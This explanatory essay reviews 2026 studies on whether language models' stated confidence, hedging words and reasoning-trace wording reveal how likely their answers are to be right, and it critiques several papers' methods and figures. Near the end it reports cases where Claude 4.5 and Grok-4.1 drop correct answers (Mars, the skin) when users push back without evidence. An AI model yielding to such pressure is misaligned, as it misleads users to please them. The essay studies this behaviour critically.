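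In their 2026 paper on hallucinations, Yona and colleagues write that state-of-the-art models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. They don't name the models or give a source for the range, which nearly matches the range in the 2024 paper. This is weak evidence that newer models behave the same way. Two other 2026 studies are more informative, one on confidence that models state as a number and one on hedges.

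### Confidence as a number

Zhang and colleagues tested 30 openly available models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on ten tasks. Eight of the tasks have fixed options, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. The models answered each question and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. On the eight fixed-option tasks, the researchers compared this rating with the probability the model assigned to its chosen option.

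Across individual questions, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.135, which accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation. But when the researchers averaged each measure over all the questions in each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation between the averages was 0.48.

Average confidence ratings can rise with average probability across models even when the ratings don't help identify which of a model's answers to trust. Suppose one model assigns its answers an average probability of 0.6 and an average confidence rating of 6, and another has averages of 0.95 and 9. A plot of these averages shows confidence and probability rising together, even if each model assigns its ratings to its answers at random.

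Much of the study's 0.48 correlation between averages comes from the difference between base models and instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. The instruction-tuned models had higher averages on both measures. The correlation fell to 0.26 among the base models alone and was practically zero among the instruction-tuned ones. The overall correlation might help someone choose between models, but it doesn't help a reader decide whether to check a particular answer.

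The correlation across individual questions is low partly because the numbers vary little. Smaller base models mostly rated their confidence at 8 or 10, which leaves little room to distinguish a shaky answer from a solid one. In larger instruction-tuned models, the answer probabilities clustered near 1. Some of the low correlation may therefore come from how intrinsic confidence was measured, and a better measure might agree more with the confidence these models state.

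The stated confidence was also poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error averaging 0.287 for instruction-tuned models and 0.191 for base models. The instruction-tuned models' ratings followed their answer probabilities slightly better across individual questions (0.172 against 0.118), though that difference could be chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can strengthen the association between stated confidence and answer probabilities while making the stated confidence less accurate.

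However, some of the gap in calibration could come from the examples in the prompts. The base models saw two worked examples that included confidence ratings, while the instruction-tuned models got only a description of the format. In a separate test, the researchers found that the ratings in such examples change the ratings that models give.

Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question raised the models' confidence ratings and weakened their correlation with answer probability. Asking models to base their ratings on their internal probabilities made no significant difference.

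The paper's abstract also says the association improves on easier items, but the evidence is shaky. Across the eight tasks, the trend was positive but far too uncertain to count as a finding. It became statistically significant only after Zhang and colleagues removed one task, Ruin Names, in which models pick out humorous edits of names. Models did fairly badly on that task, but their ratings followed their answer probabilities well. They present the result without Ruin Names as a check rather than as their main analysis.

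These ratings can still be useful for combining many answers. In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-nano and took a vote. Accuracy was 73.1 per cent when every answer counted equally. It was 75.3 per cent when they asked the model to call itself "very confident", "moderately confident" or "uncertain" and counted those answers three times, twice or once. Weighting answers by a confidence rating from 0 to 10 gave 78.3 per cent. The prompt differed for each method, so some of the gain may come from the prompt rather than the weights.

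All these results except those from the three-word scale concern stated confidence. A model could rate every answer 9 out of 10 and still hedge sensibly in its explanations.

### Could models be using hedges in their own way?

Studies of tone usually score hedges by how people read them. A model might score poorly on such a test even if its hedges carry information about its confidence. Suppose it writes "perhaps" whenever its intrinsic confidence is about 0.9 and "I think" whenever it is about 0.5. New readers would misjudge its confidence, because "perhaps" sounds less sure than "I think" to most people, but someone who had used the model for a while could learn to interpret both.

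Liu and Cohan tested this possibility on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 11 sets of questions. For each model and question set, they collected the sentences that contained a given marker and averaged the model's intrinsic confidence in them. If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, its value is 0.8. They treated the absence of a hedge as a marker too, and ignored markers that appeared fewer than ten times. A private code would work only if different markers had different values and each marker kept roughly the same value across tasks.

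Liu and Cohan conclude that the markers' values are too close together. They measure the spread with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Within a question set, it averaged 0.16 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no model exceeded 0.29. Values spread evenly from 0 to 1 would have a coefficient of 0.58.

That is a demanding standard, because people don't spread such phrases evenly either. In the 2023 survey of how people read common phrases, eight phrases range from "about even" at 0.50 to "almost certain" at 0.95, and their coefficient is about 0.19. A model that used those eight phrases exactly as people read them would have about as narrow a range as most of the 13 models. The narrow range is therefore evidence against a private code mainly for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which both scored 0.08.

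The instability between tasks is stronger evidence. For GPT-5, a typical marker's value had a coefficient of variation of 0.18 between question sets, slightly more than the 0.16 between different markers within a set. The same was true of 12 of the 13 models, and the exception, Qwen3-32B, had nearly equal figures. So a reader who learned how "probably" and "I think" differ on trivia questions couldn't rely on that difference for science questions, because the value of either phrase might change by more than the difference between them.

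Liu and Cohan also used the values to predict a model's confidence in new sentences. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 when the new questions came from the same set and 0.26 when they came from a different one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were 0.08 and 0.12.

Markers could still convey relative confidence despite these shifts. Their values might all rise or fall together while their order stays the same, so that "probably" always indicates more confidence than "I think". At first sight, the results support this. Liu and Cohan ranked each model's markers by value in every question set and correlated the rankings between sets. Most models had correlations of 0.68 or higher, where 1 means an identical order, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's was only 0.32.

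Much of this agreement disappears when sentences without a hedge are left out:

| Model | Agreement in ranking, all markers | Agreement in ranking, hedges only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Qwen3-32B fairly reliably separates hedged from unhedged sentences, but the order of its hedges changes a great deal from task to task. Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, is the exception and keeps its hedges in a stable order. For the other four models, readers can reasonably treat the presence of a hedge as informative, but they can learn little from the choice of hedge that carries over to another task.

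Even this coarse signal comes from models that Liu and Cohan had told to express uncertainty by "precisely hedging" their answers and to write at most two or three sentences. They had also switched off the models' extended reasoning or set it to the minimum. The results don't show how often these models hedge unprompted, or whether the tone of a long explanation is any more informative.

Models asked to hedge also seem to sound less sure than they are. Liu and Cohan compared each marker's value with how decisive it sounds to people, and found larger gaps for markers that models use when their confidence is high. If a model's average confidence is 0.9 when it uses a marker, the wording can overstate that confidence by at most 0.1 on average, so any large gap must come mostly from wording that sounds less sure than the model is. This matches the 2024 finding that models asked to hedge often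 did so on answers they gave consistently.

The researchers tried a different prompt on four models, telling them they were highly aware of their own confidence. Earlier work had found that such prompts bring a model's tone, as people read it, closer to its intrinsic confidence. In this test, the values of different markers moved closer together in all four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the coefficient fell from 0.29 to 0.13. A prompt can apparently improve how a model's hedging looks to people without making the meanings of its hedges more distinct.

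### What hedges reveal about correctness

Unstable hedges can still carry some information about which answers are right. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used earlier psychological research to compile a table of 115 phrases and their numerical values, based on an average of 336 human ratings per phrase. "Impossible" has a value of 0, "toss-up" 0.50 and "definite" 0.99. They scored each answer by averaging the values of all the phrases in it.

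They tested this on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, using prompts that included the list of phrases and five worked examples. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, right answers tended to be worded more confidently than wrong ones, with an AUROC above the 0.5 expected by chance. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, GPT-4o's wording separated right from wrong answers better than two common measures of intrinsic confidence, including semantic entropy. Across the wider tests, though, strong measures of intrinsic confidence usually did better.

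The failure was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the AUROC was 0.41. Given a wrong answer and a right one, the wrong one was somewhat more likely to sound surer. Picking solutions to check at random would have worked better than using the human table.

Duan and colleagues then asked whether other values would work better for these models. Their method, VOCAL, ignores how people read the phrases and learns a value for each one from answers already marked right or wrong. In simplified notation, it looks for the values $c$ that minimise

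$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{y}\Bigl[z_y \log \bar{c}_y + (1-z_y)\log(1-\bar{c}_y)\Bigr] + \gamma\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}(c_i-c_j)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $\bar{c}_y$ is the average value of the phrases in answer $y$, and $z_y$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first part penalises values that make wrong answers look sure. An answer scored at 0.9 adds 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. If "I think" always appeared alone, this part would be smallest when the value of "I think" equalled the share of answers containing it that were right. VOCAL therefore in effect measures how often the model is right when it uses a phrase, adjusted for answers that contain several phrases.

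The second part helps with rare phrases by pulling similar phrases towards similar values. $W_{ij}$ is the similarity between two phrases, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull. Duan and colleagues measure similarity by shared sequences of three items, which for phrases this short presumably means three letters. If so, "likely" and "unlikely" count as similar because they share four of their six distinct sequences, while "likely" and "probable" share none. The pull is weak by default, but it could move the value of a phrase with little data in the wrong direction.

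VOCAL improved on the human table across models and question sets. The largest gain that Duan and colleagues highlight is on GSM8K, where it raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.41 to about 0.6. But reversing the human table, so that confident-sounding answers count as doubtful, would have raised it to 0.59, so VOCAL may have learned little more there than to make that reversal.

Elsewhere the results were mixed. In six comparisons with other measures that need only one answer per question, VOCAL came first five times, and its AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.72. It often matched methods that need several answers, although some of those did better on TriviaQA. VOCAL also had the advantage of learning from 300 marked questions per dataset, while the other methods used none. Intrinsic confidence typically scores 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions, and most of VOCAL's scores were at or below the bottom of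 that range.

The values that VOCAL learned for GPT-4o on SciQ look very different from the human ones:

| Phrase | Human value | Value learned for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Confident | 0.900 | 0.839 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

The zero in the last row probably means only that "likely" had the lowest value on the list, since it is hard to believe that GPT-4o is always wrong when it says "likely". All the learned values that Duan and colleagues list for this comparison are multiples of 1/31, to three decimal places. This would happen if the original values covered a range of 0.31, and someone rounded them to two decimals and then stretched them to run from 0 to 1. If so, the two columns aren't on the same scale.

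The order would still be informative, because few readers would guess that GPT-4o was right more often after "I think" than after "very likely". But the difference between its surest and least sure phrases would be 0.31 rather than 1, and the paper's claim that GPT-4o gives "very likely" a probability of only 0.355 would not hold.

Duan and colleagues also trained VOCAL on one model's answers to SciQ and tested it on another's, getting AUROC values between 0.60 and 0.72. So different models seem to use hedges in partly similar ways on the same questions. This is compatible with Liu and Cohan's results, because they found that the meaning of a hedge was unstable across tasks. In both studies, hedges carry a modest signal within one kind of task, and making good use of it would require marked answers from that task.

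### Hard questions and easy ones

Whether a model looks overconfident depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for the probability that their answers were correct. The newest, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, were from 2025. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence and were right 79 per cent of the time, but the direction of the error varied by test. They were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test, and nearly all of them were underconfident on science questions and on reading comprehension from a college admission test.

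Because these tests differ in more than difficulty, the researchers built LifeEval, a test whose difficulty they could control. They tell a model someone's sex and an age that the person has already reached, and ask it to guess the age at death. The model also gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers check this against the actual probability from American life tables. For the one-year range, models stated a probability of 34.2 per cent on average, but the actual figure was 9.6 per cent. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5 per cent, but the actual figure was 92.0 per cent.

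Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. It can arise without a general tendency towards overconfidence. If a model gives 80 per cent confidence on every question, but is right on 95 per cent of easy questions and 50 per cent of hard ones, it will be underconfident by 15 points on the easy ones and overconfident by 30 on the hard ones. The effect requires only that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. The average overconfidence in any study therefore depends partly on which questions the researchers chose, and a model can appear to become less overconfident simply because a test has become easy for it.

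The models differed greatly in how far they adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the question. Michael and colleagues calculated the slope at which overconfidence rises as LifeEval questions get harder. A slope of 1 means roughly that the model ignores difficulty, and 0 that it adjusts fully. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and an average stated confidence of 79.8 per cent, when its actual chance of being right was 53.0 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slope of 0.092, and its average confidence was within half a percentage point of its actual chance of being right.

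The five reasoning models had an average slope of 0.168, compared with 0.732 for the other six. Reasoning may not explain the difference, because the second group also contains older and smaller models, and one of its newer members, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a slope of 0.192, about the same as o3. LifeEval is also a favourable test. Its questions are easy to rank by difficulty, unlike obscure trivia questions, because guessing within one year is clearly harder than guessing within 20. The life tables may also have been in the models' training data.

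This study measured stated numbers too. In 54 cases a model wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure" instead, and the researchers dropped those responses because they had no rule for scoring them.

Liu and Cohan's results suggest that hedges have a similar problem. In several models, including GPT-5, the model's confidence when it used a given marker tended to be higher on question sets where it was more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.63 for GPT-5. The same "I think" can therefore accompany a fairly confident answer on an easy set and a less confident one on a hard set. A reader who gives the phrase a fixed meaning will trust it too much on the hard questions and too little on the easy ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro barely showed this pattern, with a correlation of 0.07.

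## Does the wording of written-out reasoning show where it is wrong?

The hedges that Liu and Cohan studied came from short answers written with little or no extended reasoning. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, with frequent second thoughts such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me double-check". This gives readers far more wording to judge by. But writing out this reasoning also changes the model's confidence, because the model predicts each word based partly on what it has already written.

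### What reasoning does to confidence

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured this change in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They ran the same models with and without a prompt to reason step by step and checked how well several measures of intrinsic confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

Their main score is the prediction rejection ratio. Suppose someone throws out a model's answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and records the error rate among the rest. The faster the error rate falls, the better the confidence measure. The ratio is the improvement over throwing out answers at random, divided by the improvement from a perfect ranking, in which all the wrong answers go first. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0. A negative score means wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than right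 ones. Like AUROC, the ratio measures discrimination, not calibration.

The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. Each pair gives the result without reasoning first, then the result with it.

| Questions | Accuracy | Ratio for answer probability | Ratio for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.525 → 0.264 |
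| General knowledge | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| Expert-level subjects | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| Visual mathematics | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.345 → 0.684 |

Answer probability became a worse guide on all four sets, including the two where reasoning improved the answers. Agreement among ten repeated answers became a better guide on three. On pet breeds, where reasoning doesn't help, agreement became half as useful, although Welch and colleagues describe it as reliable on every set. They also asked the model whether its answer was correct and measured the probability of "yes". This measure got much worse on pet breeds, barely changed on general knowledge and improved slightly on the other two. They report the same trends in three other models.

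They then compared this model with a version that its developers had trained to reason. On visual mathematics, the reasoning version was right 80 per cent of the time, but the ratio for its answer probability was 0.011, practically random, while the ratio for agreement was 0.767. Because these are two separate models, some of the difference between them may come from other aspects of the training.

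Reasoning can still be worth using when it makes a model's probabilities worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. On visual mathematics, someone who withheld the lowest-probability answers would still accept fewer wrong answers with reasoning than without it, because the model made fewer errors.

Welch and colleagues call the cause implicit answer conditioning. Without reasoning, the model predicts the answer from the question alone, but with reasoning it also uses the trace, which by then usually contains an answer. If a trace about Kazakhstan ends with the conclusion that the capital must be Almaty, then "Almaty" is almost certain to come next. That probability is high because the answer fits the trace, even if the trace is wrong.

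A little probability theory shows why agreement can hold up better. If $q$ is the question, $r$ a trace and $a$ an answer, then

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r)$$

Suppose 55 per cent of the traces a model might write conclude in favour of Almaty and 45 per cent in favour of Astana, and the model then repeats the trace's conclusion as its answer with a probability of 0.99. After any one trace, the answer looks 99 per cent certain, but the overall probability of Almaty is 0.55 × 0.99 + 0.45 × 0.01, or about 0.55. Asking the question again produces a new trace each time, so agreement among, say, ten answers estimates the 0.55, but requires ten traces instead of one.

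In one of the paper's examples, a model gives a length as 3 inches when the correct answer is 2, and its confidence rises as the trace converges on the wrong figure. Across the tests, answer probability rose by about the same amount for right and wrong answers. Adding the same amount to every answer would not change their ranking, so the rise must also vary from answer to answer for reasons unrelated to correctness.

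One such reason seems to be how often the trace names the answer. Models gave a higher probability to answers that the trace named more often, even when those answers were wrong. Longer traces went with lower confidence, presumably because models write more about harder questions, so length cannot explain the rise.

To test this explanation, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 general-knowledge questions where the trace contained the final answer. They blanked out every mention of that answer and recalculated its probability. The ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the model's 0.498 without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random words raised it only to 0.210. This is good evidence that naming the answer inflates confidence, at least on general knowledge. The test is harder to interpret on mathematics, because blanking out random words did substantial damage.

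### Does more reasoning make models overconfident?

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, found that confidence is also a poor guide in text-based reasoning models. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, 700 multiple-choice questions and challenged their correct answers with eight follow-ups, such as "Are you sure?". Confidence averaged 93.5 per cent, with most scores close to that, and its AUROC was 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Li and colleagues suggest that a model "talks itself into" high confidence by writing long justifications.

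The evidence for that explanation is thin. They did not run the same models without reasoning, although an earlier study by some of the same researchers had found confidence more informative in standard models. The figure of 93.5 per cent also owes a good deal to their formula. They asked models to end with "The correct answer: X" and averaged over all five tokens of that phrase:

$$\text{conf} = \bigl(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_X\bigr)^{1/5}$$

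The prompt specifies the first four tokens, so their probabilities should be close to 1, which makes the score roughly the fifth root of the probability of the chosen letter. A score of 0.935 then corresponds to a probability of 0.71, and even a letter with a probability of 0.55 would score 0.89. The scores would therefore cluster near the top of the range even if the model were only moderately confident.

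The AUROC of 0.57 is a more reliable result, because taking a fifth root doesn't change the order of the answers, but it may describe only one model. A related breakdown by confidence covers 579 questions, and GPT-5.1 alone initially got 578 right.

Stated confidence behaves differently from answer probability. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked nine reasoning models to estimate 400 statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who score extremely high in conscientiousness. With each estimate, the models gave an interval that should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. The intervals contained it only 9 to 44 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the reasoning effort.

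The researchers set the effort to low, medium or high where a model allowed it. Across all the models, effort did not significantly change accuracy or the share of intervals that contained the true value. The intervals got wider relative to the estimates as effort rose, but not by enough to matter. The choice of model mattered much more. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with only 9.5 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

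Comparisons between effort levels are not quite fair because models answered different numbers of questions at each level. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no usable answer to 89 per cent of the questions, mostly because it used its whole allowance on the trace. Hobor and colleagues note that the questions models did answer at low effort tended to be easier. This would make low effort look better than it is and could have hidden a modest benefit from reasoning.

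Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that longer reasoning can make a model more overconfident. In their account, the first few words of a trace commit the model to a hypothesis and later words mostly add support for it, so confidence grows while the chance of being right stays the same. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions with four prompts, which ranged from asking for a direct answer to asking the model to explore several approaches and check its work.

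Their own results mostly point the other way:

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 |

Stated confidence started close to its maximum and had little room to grow, while accuracy rose a great deal, so the model was about half as overconfident with heavy reasoning as with none. Medium reasoning did worse than light reasoning, but there were so few questions that the difference could easily be chance. Only 42 per cent of responses across the whole experiment contained both a usable answer and a usable confidence score.

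The argument for drift depends on expected calibration error, which the researchers report as 0.044 without reasoning and 0.104 with light reasoning. These values cannot be right if the gaps between average confidence and accuracy are correct. Opposite gaps in different bins do not cancel out in the calibration error, so it cannot be smaller than the overall gap. Without reasoning, it would have to be at least 0.493.

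### Which words go with a confident answer?

*Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis* (Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026) looked for the words in a trace that go with a higher or lower answer probability. The researchers tested six reasoning models, and three ordinary models prompted to reason step by step, on 21,500 multiple-choice questions from five sets covering mathematics, science, reading comprehension and everyday situations. After each trace, they added "So, the answer is" and measured the probability of the model's chosen option relative to the others.

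They then counted the words and short phrases in each trace and used a method called lasso regression to give each phrase a weight:

$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta}\;\frac{1}{2D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\Bigl(y_i - \frac{f_i}{\lVert f_i\rVert}\cdot\beta\Bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |\beta_j|$$

$D$ is the number of traces, $y_i$ is the answer probability after trace $i$, and $f_i$ lists how often each phrase occurs in it. Dividing by $\lVert f_i\rVert$ stops long traces from counting more just because they contain more words. The first part of the formula fits the weights $\beta$ to predict the answer probability. The second part penalizes nonzero weights, so phrases that add little to the prediction drop out, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A phrase with a positive weight is associated with a higher answer probability.

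In their discussion, Ozaki and colleagues list "maybe" and "perhaps" among the expressions that raise confidence. Their tables show something else. "Perhaps" on its own has a strongly negative weight in two of the models they discuss, and only some longer phrases that contain it are positive. These are two versions of DeepSeek-R1, one built on Qwen and one on Llama:

| Phrase | R1 Qwen | R1 Llama |
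|---|---|---|
| perhaps | −3.89 | −3.28 |
| answer alternatively perhaps | +1.25 | +1.03 |
| answer wait let | +1.54 | +1.31 |
| matching options wait perhaps | −5.14 | not listed |
| problem wait maybe problem | not listed | −3.01 |
| really stuck | −8.76 | not listed |

"Maybe" is also strongly negative in Phi-4, at −4.69. So hedges mostly go with a lower answer probability, as one would hope.

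"Wait" is more surprising because it sounds like doubt, yet on its own it has a weight of +1.37 in R1 Llama. Longer phrases in R1 Llama's list, such as "answer wait let double" and "option let double check", suggest why. They look like what remains of sentences such as "So that is the answer. Wait, let me double-check" after the analysis dropped the small words. By the time "wait" appears, the trace has already named an answer, and Welch and colleagues found that naming an answer makes it more probable.

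In that position, "wait" introduces a check on an answer that is more or less settled. In "problem wait maybe problem", it seems to come when the model writes that the question itself may be faulty, and the answer probability is low. Readers therefore can't take "wait" as a sign that the answer is still open. They need to see what comes just before it and whether the check changes anything.

The weights should be read with some caution. The missing small words may include "not", in which case the analysis cannot distinguish "sure" from "not sure". Some of the most negative phrases, such as "km upstream" and "pythagorean theorem", identify mathematics problems, on which the models were less confident. If models also write "perhaps" more often in mathematics, the subject could account for part of that word's negative weight. The regression can only partly correct for this.

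The same phrase can also have a positive weight in one model and a negative weight in another. Ozaki and colleagues found no phrase with a consistent effect across models, so a list of telltale phrases for one model is unlikely to be much use for another. Liu and Cohan found similar instability between tasks.

### Do the words cause the confidence?

A phrase can appear alongside high confidence without causing it. For each model, Ozaki and colleagues therefore took the five phrases with the most positive weights and told the model to avoid them when it answered again. As a check, they also told it to use the phrases, which should have made calibration worse.

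| Model | Calibration error: original | Told to avoid | Told to use | Accuracy: original | Told to avoid | Told to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.312 | 0.627 | 0.630 | 0.616 |
| R1 Llama | 0.245 | 0.079 | 0.267 | 0.620 | 0.251 | 0.488 |
| R1 Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.759 | 0.826 | 0.815 |
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 | 0.510 | 0.553 | 0.496 |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.209 | 0.795 | 0.734 | 0.714 |
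| GPT-oss | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.783 | 0.795 | 0.791 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.121 | 0.146 | 0.148 | 0.382 | 0.282 | 0.240 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.245 | 0.274 | 0.501 | 0.297 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.245 |

The researchers conclude that avoiding the phrases improves calibration without reducing performance, and that the phrases therefore influence confidence. Calibration error did fall in seven of the nine models. Phi-4 mini is the most favourable case, because its calibration error more than halved and its accuracy hardly changed.

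But the claim about performance is wrong for three of the models. R1 Llama's accuracy fell from 62 to 25 per cent, about what guessing would achieve on these questions, while Phi-4's and Llama 3.3's fell by 6 and 10 percentage points. R1 Llama's drop to chance-level accuracy also explains its low calibration error of 0.079, since a model can be well calibrated but useless if it guesses among four options and gives its guess a probability of about 0.33.

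The evidence for a causal effect is weak too. Telling models to use the phrases lowered the calibration error in five of the nine models, although a causal effect should have raised it. For R1 Qwen3, instructions to use the phrases and to avoid them had almost the same effect on calibration and accuracy. The most likely explanation is that any additional instruction about wording changes how a model reasons. Telling models to avoid five unrelated phrases would have been a better control.

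Two of the original scores also look odd. Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion parameters, was right 27 per cent of the time, close to guessing, while Phi-4 mini, with 4 billion, was right 66 per cent of the time. A fault in how the researchers prompted the larger model or read its answers seems more likely than a real difference in ability. If so, the jump in Qwen 2.5's accuracy to 50 per cent may be little evidence of the phrases' effect.

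Masking and prompting test different things. Welch and colleagues blanked out the answer in an existing trace and left the rest unchanged, so they could attribute the change in probability to the missing words. Ozaki and colleagues instead gave the model a new instruction, and it wrote a new trace, which might differ from the first in its argument as well as its phrasing.

### Do hedges point to errors?

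Ideally, a hedge would mark the step where the reasoning goes wrong. The available studies only test whether the wording of a whole rationale predicts if the final answer is right, which is an easier test. If a model confidently says that Kazakhstan's capital is "Astana, because it is the largest city", that counts as a success because the answer is right, even though Almaty is larger.

Ozaki and colleagues ran a second regression to predict correctness from the phrases in a trace. For most combinations of reasoning model and phrase length, the AUROC was exactly 0.50. Phi-4 scored 0.50 at every length, apparently because the regression gave all its phrases a weight of zero and so made the same prediction for every trace. Single words predicted correctness better in two models, with an AUROC of 0.67 for Nemotron and 0.77 for GPT-oss. In Nemotron, "perhaps" and "alternatively" were associated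 with both lower confidence and more errors. However, some of the predictive power may again come from words that identify the subject, since the models made more errors on some sets of questions than on others.

Short justifications provide stronger evidence that hedges signal errors. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet label what teachers said in mathematics lessons by teaching move, such as restating a pupil's words or pressing a pupil for reasons. Each model briefly explained its labels, and the researchers compared 30,300 labels with those of trained mathematics educators.

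They counted tentative words, such as "might", "could" and "possibly", with a standard dictionary. Explanations of wrong labels contained significantly more of them, and the researchers put the ratio at about five to one. Words such as "think" and "realize" were also more common in explanations of wrong labels. Words such as "because" and "therefore" were more common in explanations of right labels, but they were rare in both, at 0.18 per 100 words for right labels and 0.12 for wrong ones. If each explanation is 20 words long, roughly one in 28 explanations of right labels would contain such a word, compared with one in 42 for wrong labels, so a reader can infer almost nothing from its absence.

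The tentative words may not express the models' doubt. As an example of the pattern, Ahtisham and colleagues quote Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanation for a wrong label, which describes the teacher as clarifying the idea that a measurement "might not be the whole volume" because an object is floating. They read "might" as a sign of the model's uncertainty, but it is part of the idea being discussed in the lesson. Gemini's own claim, that the teacher is rephrasing the pupil's question, has no hedge. This is the problem of scope again, since a dictionary of tentative words cannot show which claim each word qualifies.

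Words about thinking raise the same difficulty. The researchers interpret them as a sign that the model is narrating its own thoughts instead of giving evidence. But in one of their examples of a wrong explanation, "their thinking" refers to what a teacher asks pupils to explain. Some of these words may be more common in wrong explanations only because certain kinds of classroom talk are harder to label.

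The researchers also trained a classifier to detect wrong labels from the explanations. It was right 81 per cent of the time, with an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines the share of the classifier's detections that are correct with the share of wrong labels it finds. Their figures imply that right and wrong labels were split about 54 to 46 per cent, in one direction or the other. Always guessing the more common kind would be right 54 per cent of the time and could score 0.70 on F1. The classifier clearly does better than that, but it has access to every word of the explanations, not only the hedges.

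Many of the useful words were specific to the task. When a model said that a teacher was restating a pupil's words, "verbatim" in the explanation suggested that the label was right, and "clarify" suggested that it was wrong, because a clarification usually changes the words. A reader who knows the definition of restating could spot that error without considering the tone. The explanation describes what the model took the teacher to be doing, and sometimes that description contradicts the label.

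The 81 per cent may also be somewhat too high. All four models labelled the same lessons, and the researchers split the labels at random into training and test sets. Different models' explanations of the same remark could therefore end up in both sets, which would let the classifier learn which remarks were difficult. Putting all the labels from each lesson in the same set would have reduced this risk.

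The classifier had the most trouble with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose wrong explanations read more like its right ones. It reached an F1 of 0.75 on that model and more than 0.85 on o3 and GPT-5. Length also helped a little, since explanations of wrong labels were longer for most teaching moves. The exception was getting pupils to relate to one another's ideas, where a correct explanation has to describe a teacher and two pupils.

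These explanations briefly justify a label, and they may not behave like a trace that a model writes while working towards an answer. In a long trace, "might" can introduce an idea that the model considers and rejects, and the rejection may be a sign of good reasoning. A count of tentative words doesn't distinguish this "might" from one in the final conclusion.

A model can even express doubt while giving up a right answer. In one exchange that Li and colleagues reproduce, Claude 4.5 correctly identifies Mars as the Red Planet. The user replies that most people disagree. The model writes that it should reconsider and changes its answer to Venus, although the user has offered no evidence about planets. A reader who took this doubt as a sign that the first answer was unreliable would be misled.

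Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy of the nine models, at 95 per cent. It also abandoned right answers most often, giving up 347 of 664 at least once during the eight challenges. GPT-OSS-120B gave up 30 of 621. How readily a model expresses second thoughts under pressure therefore seems to depend at least as much on which model it is as on whether its answer is wrong.

A model can also move to a wrong answer without any sign of doubt. In one example, Grok-4.1 correctly names the skin as the largest organ of the human body, then switches to the liver when the user suggests it. The model explains that the liver would be the largest if they were considering internal organs specifically. That explanation is true and contains no hedge, but it answers a different question.

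## Why do models sound surer than they should?

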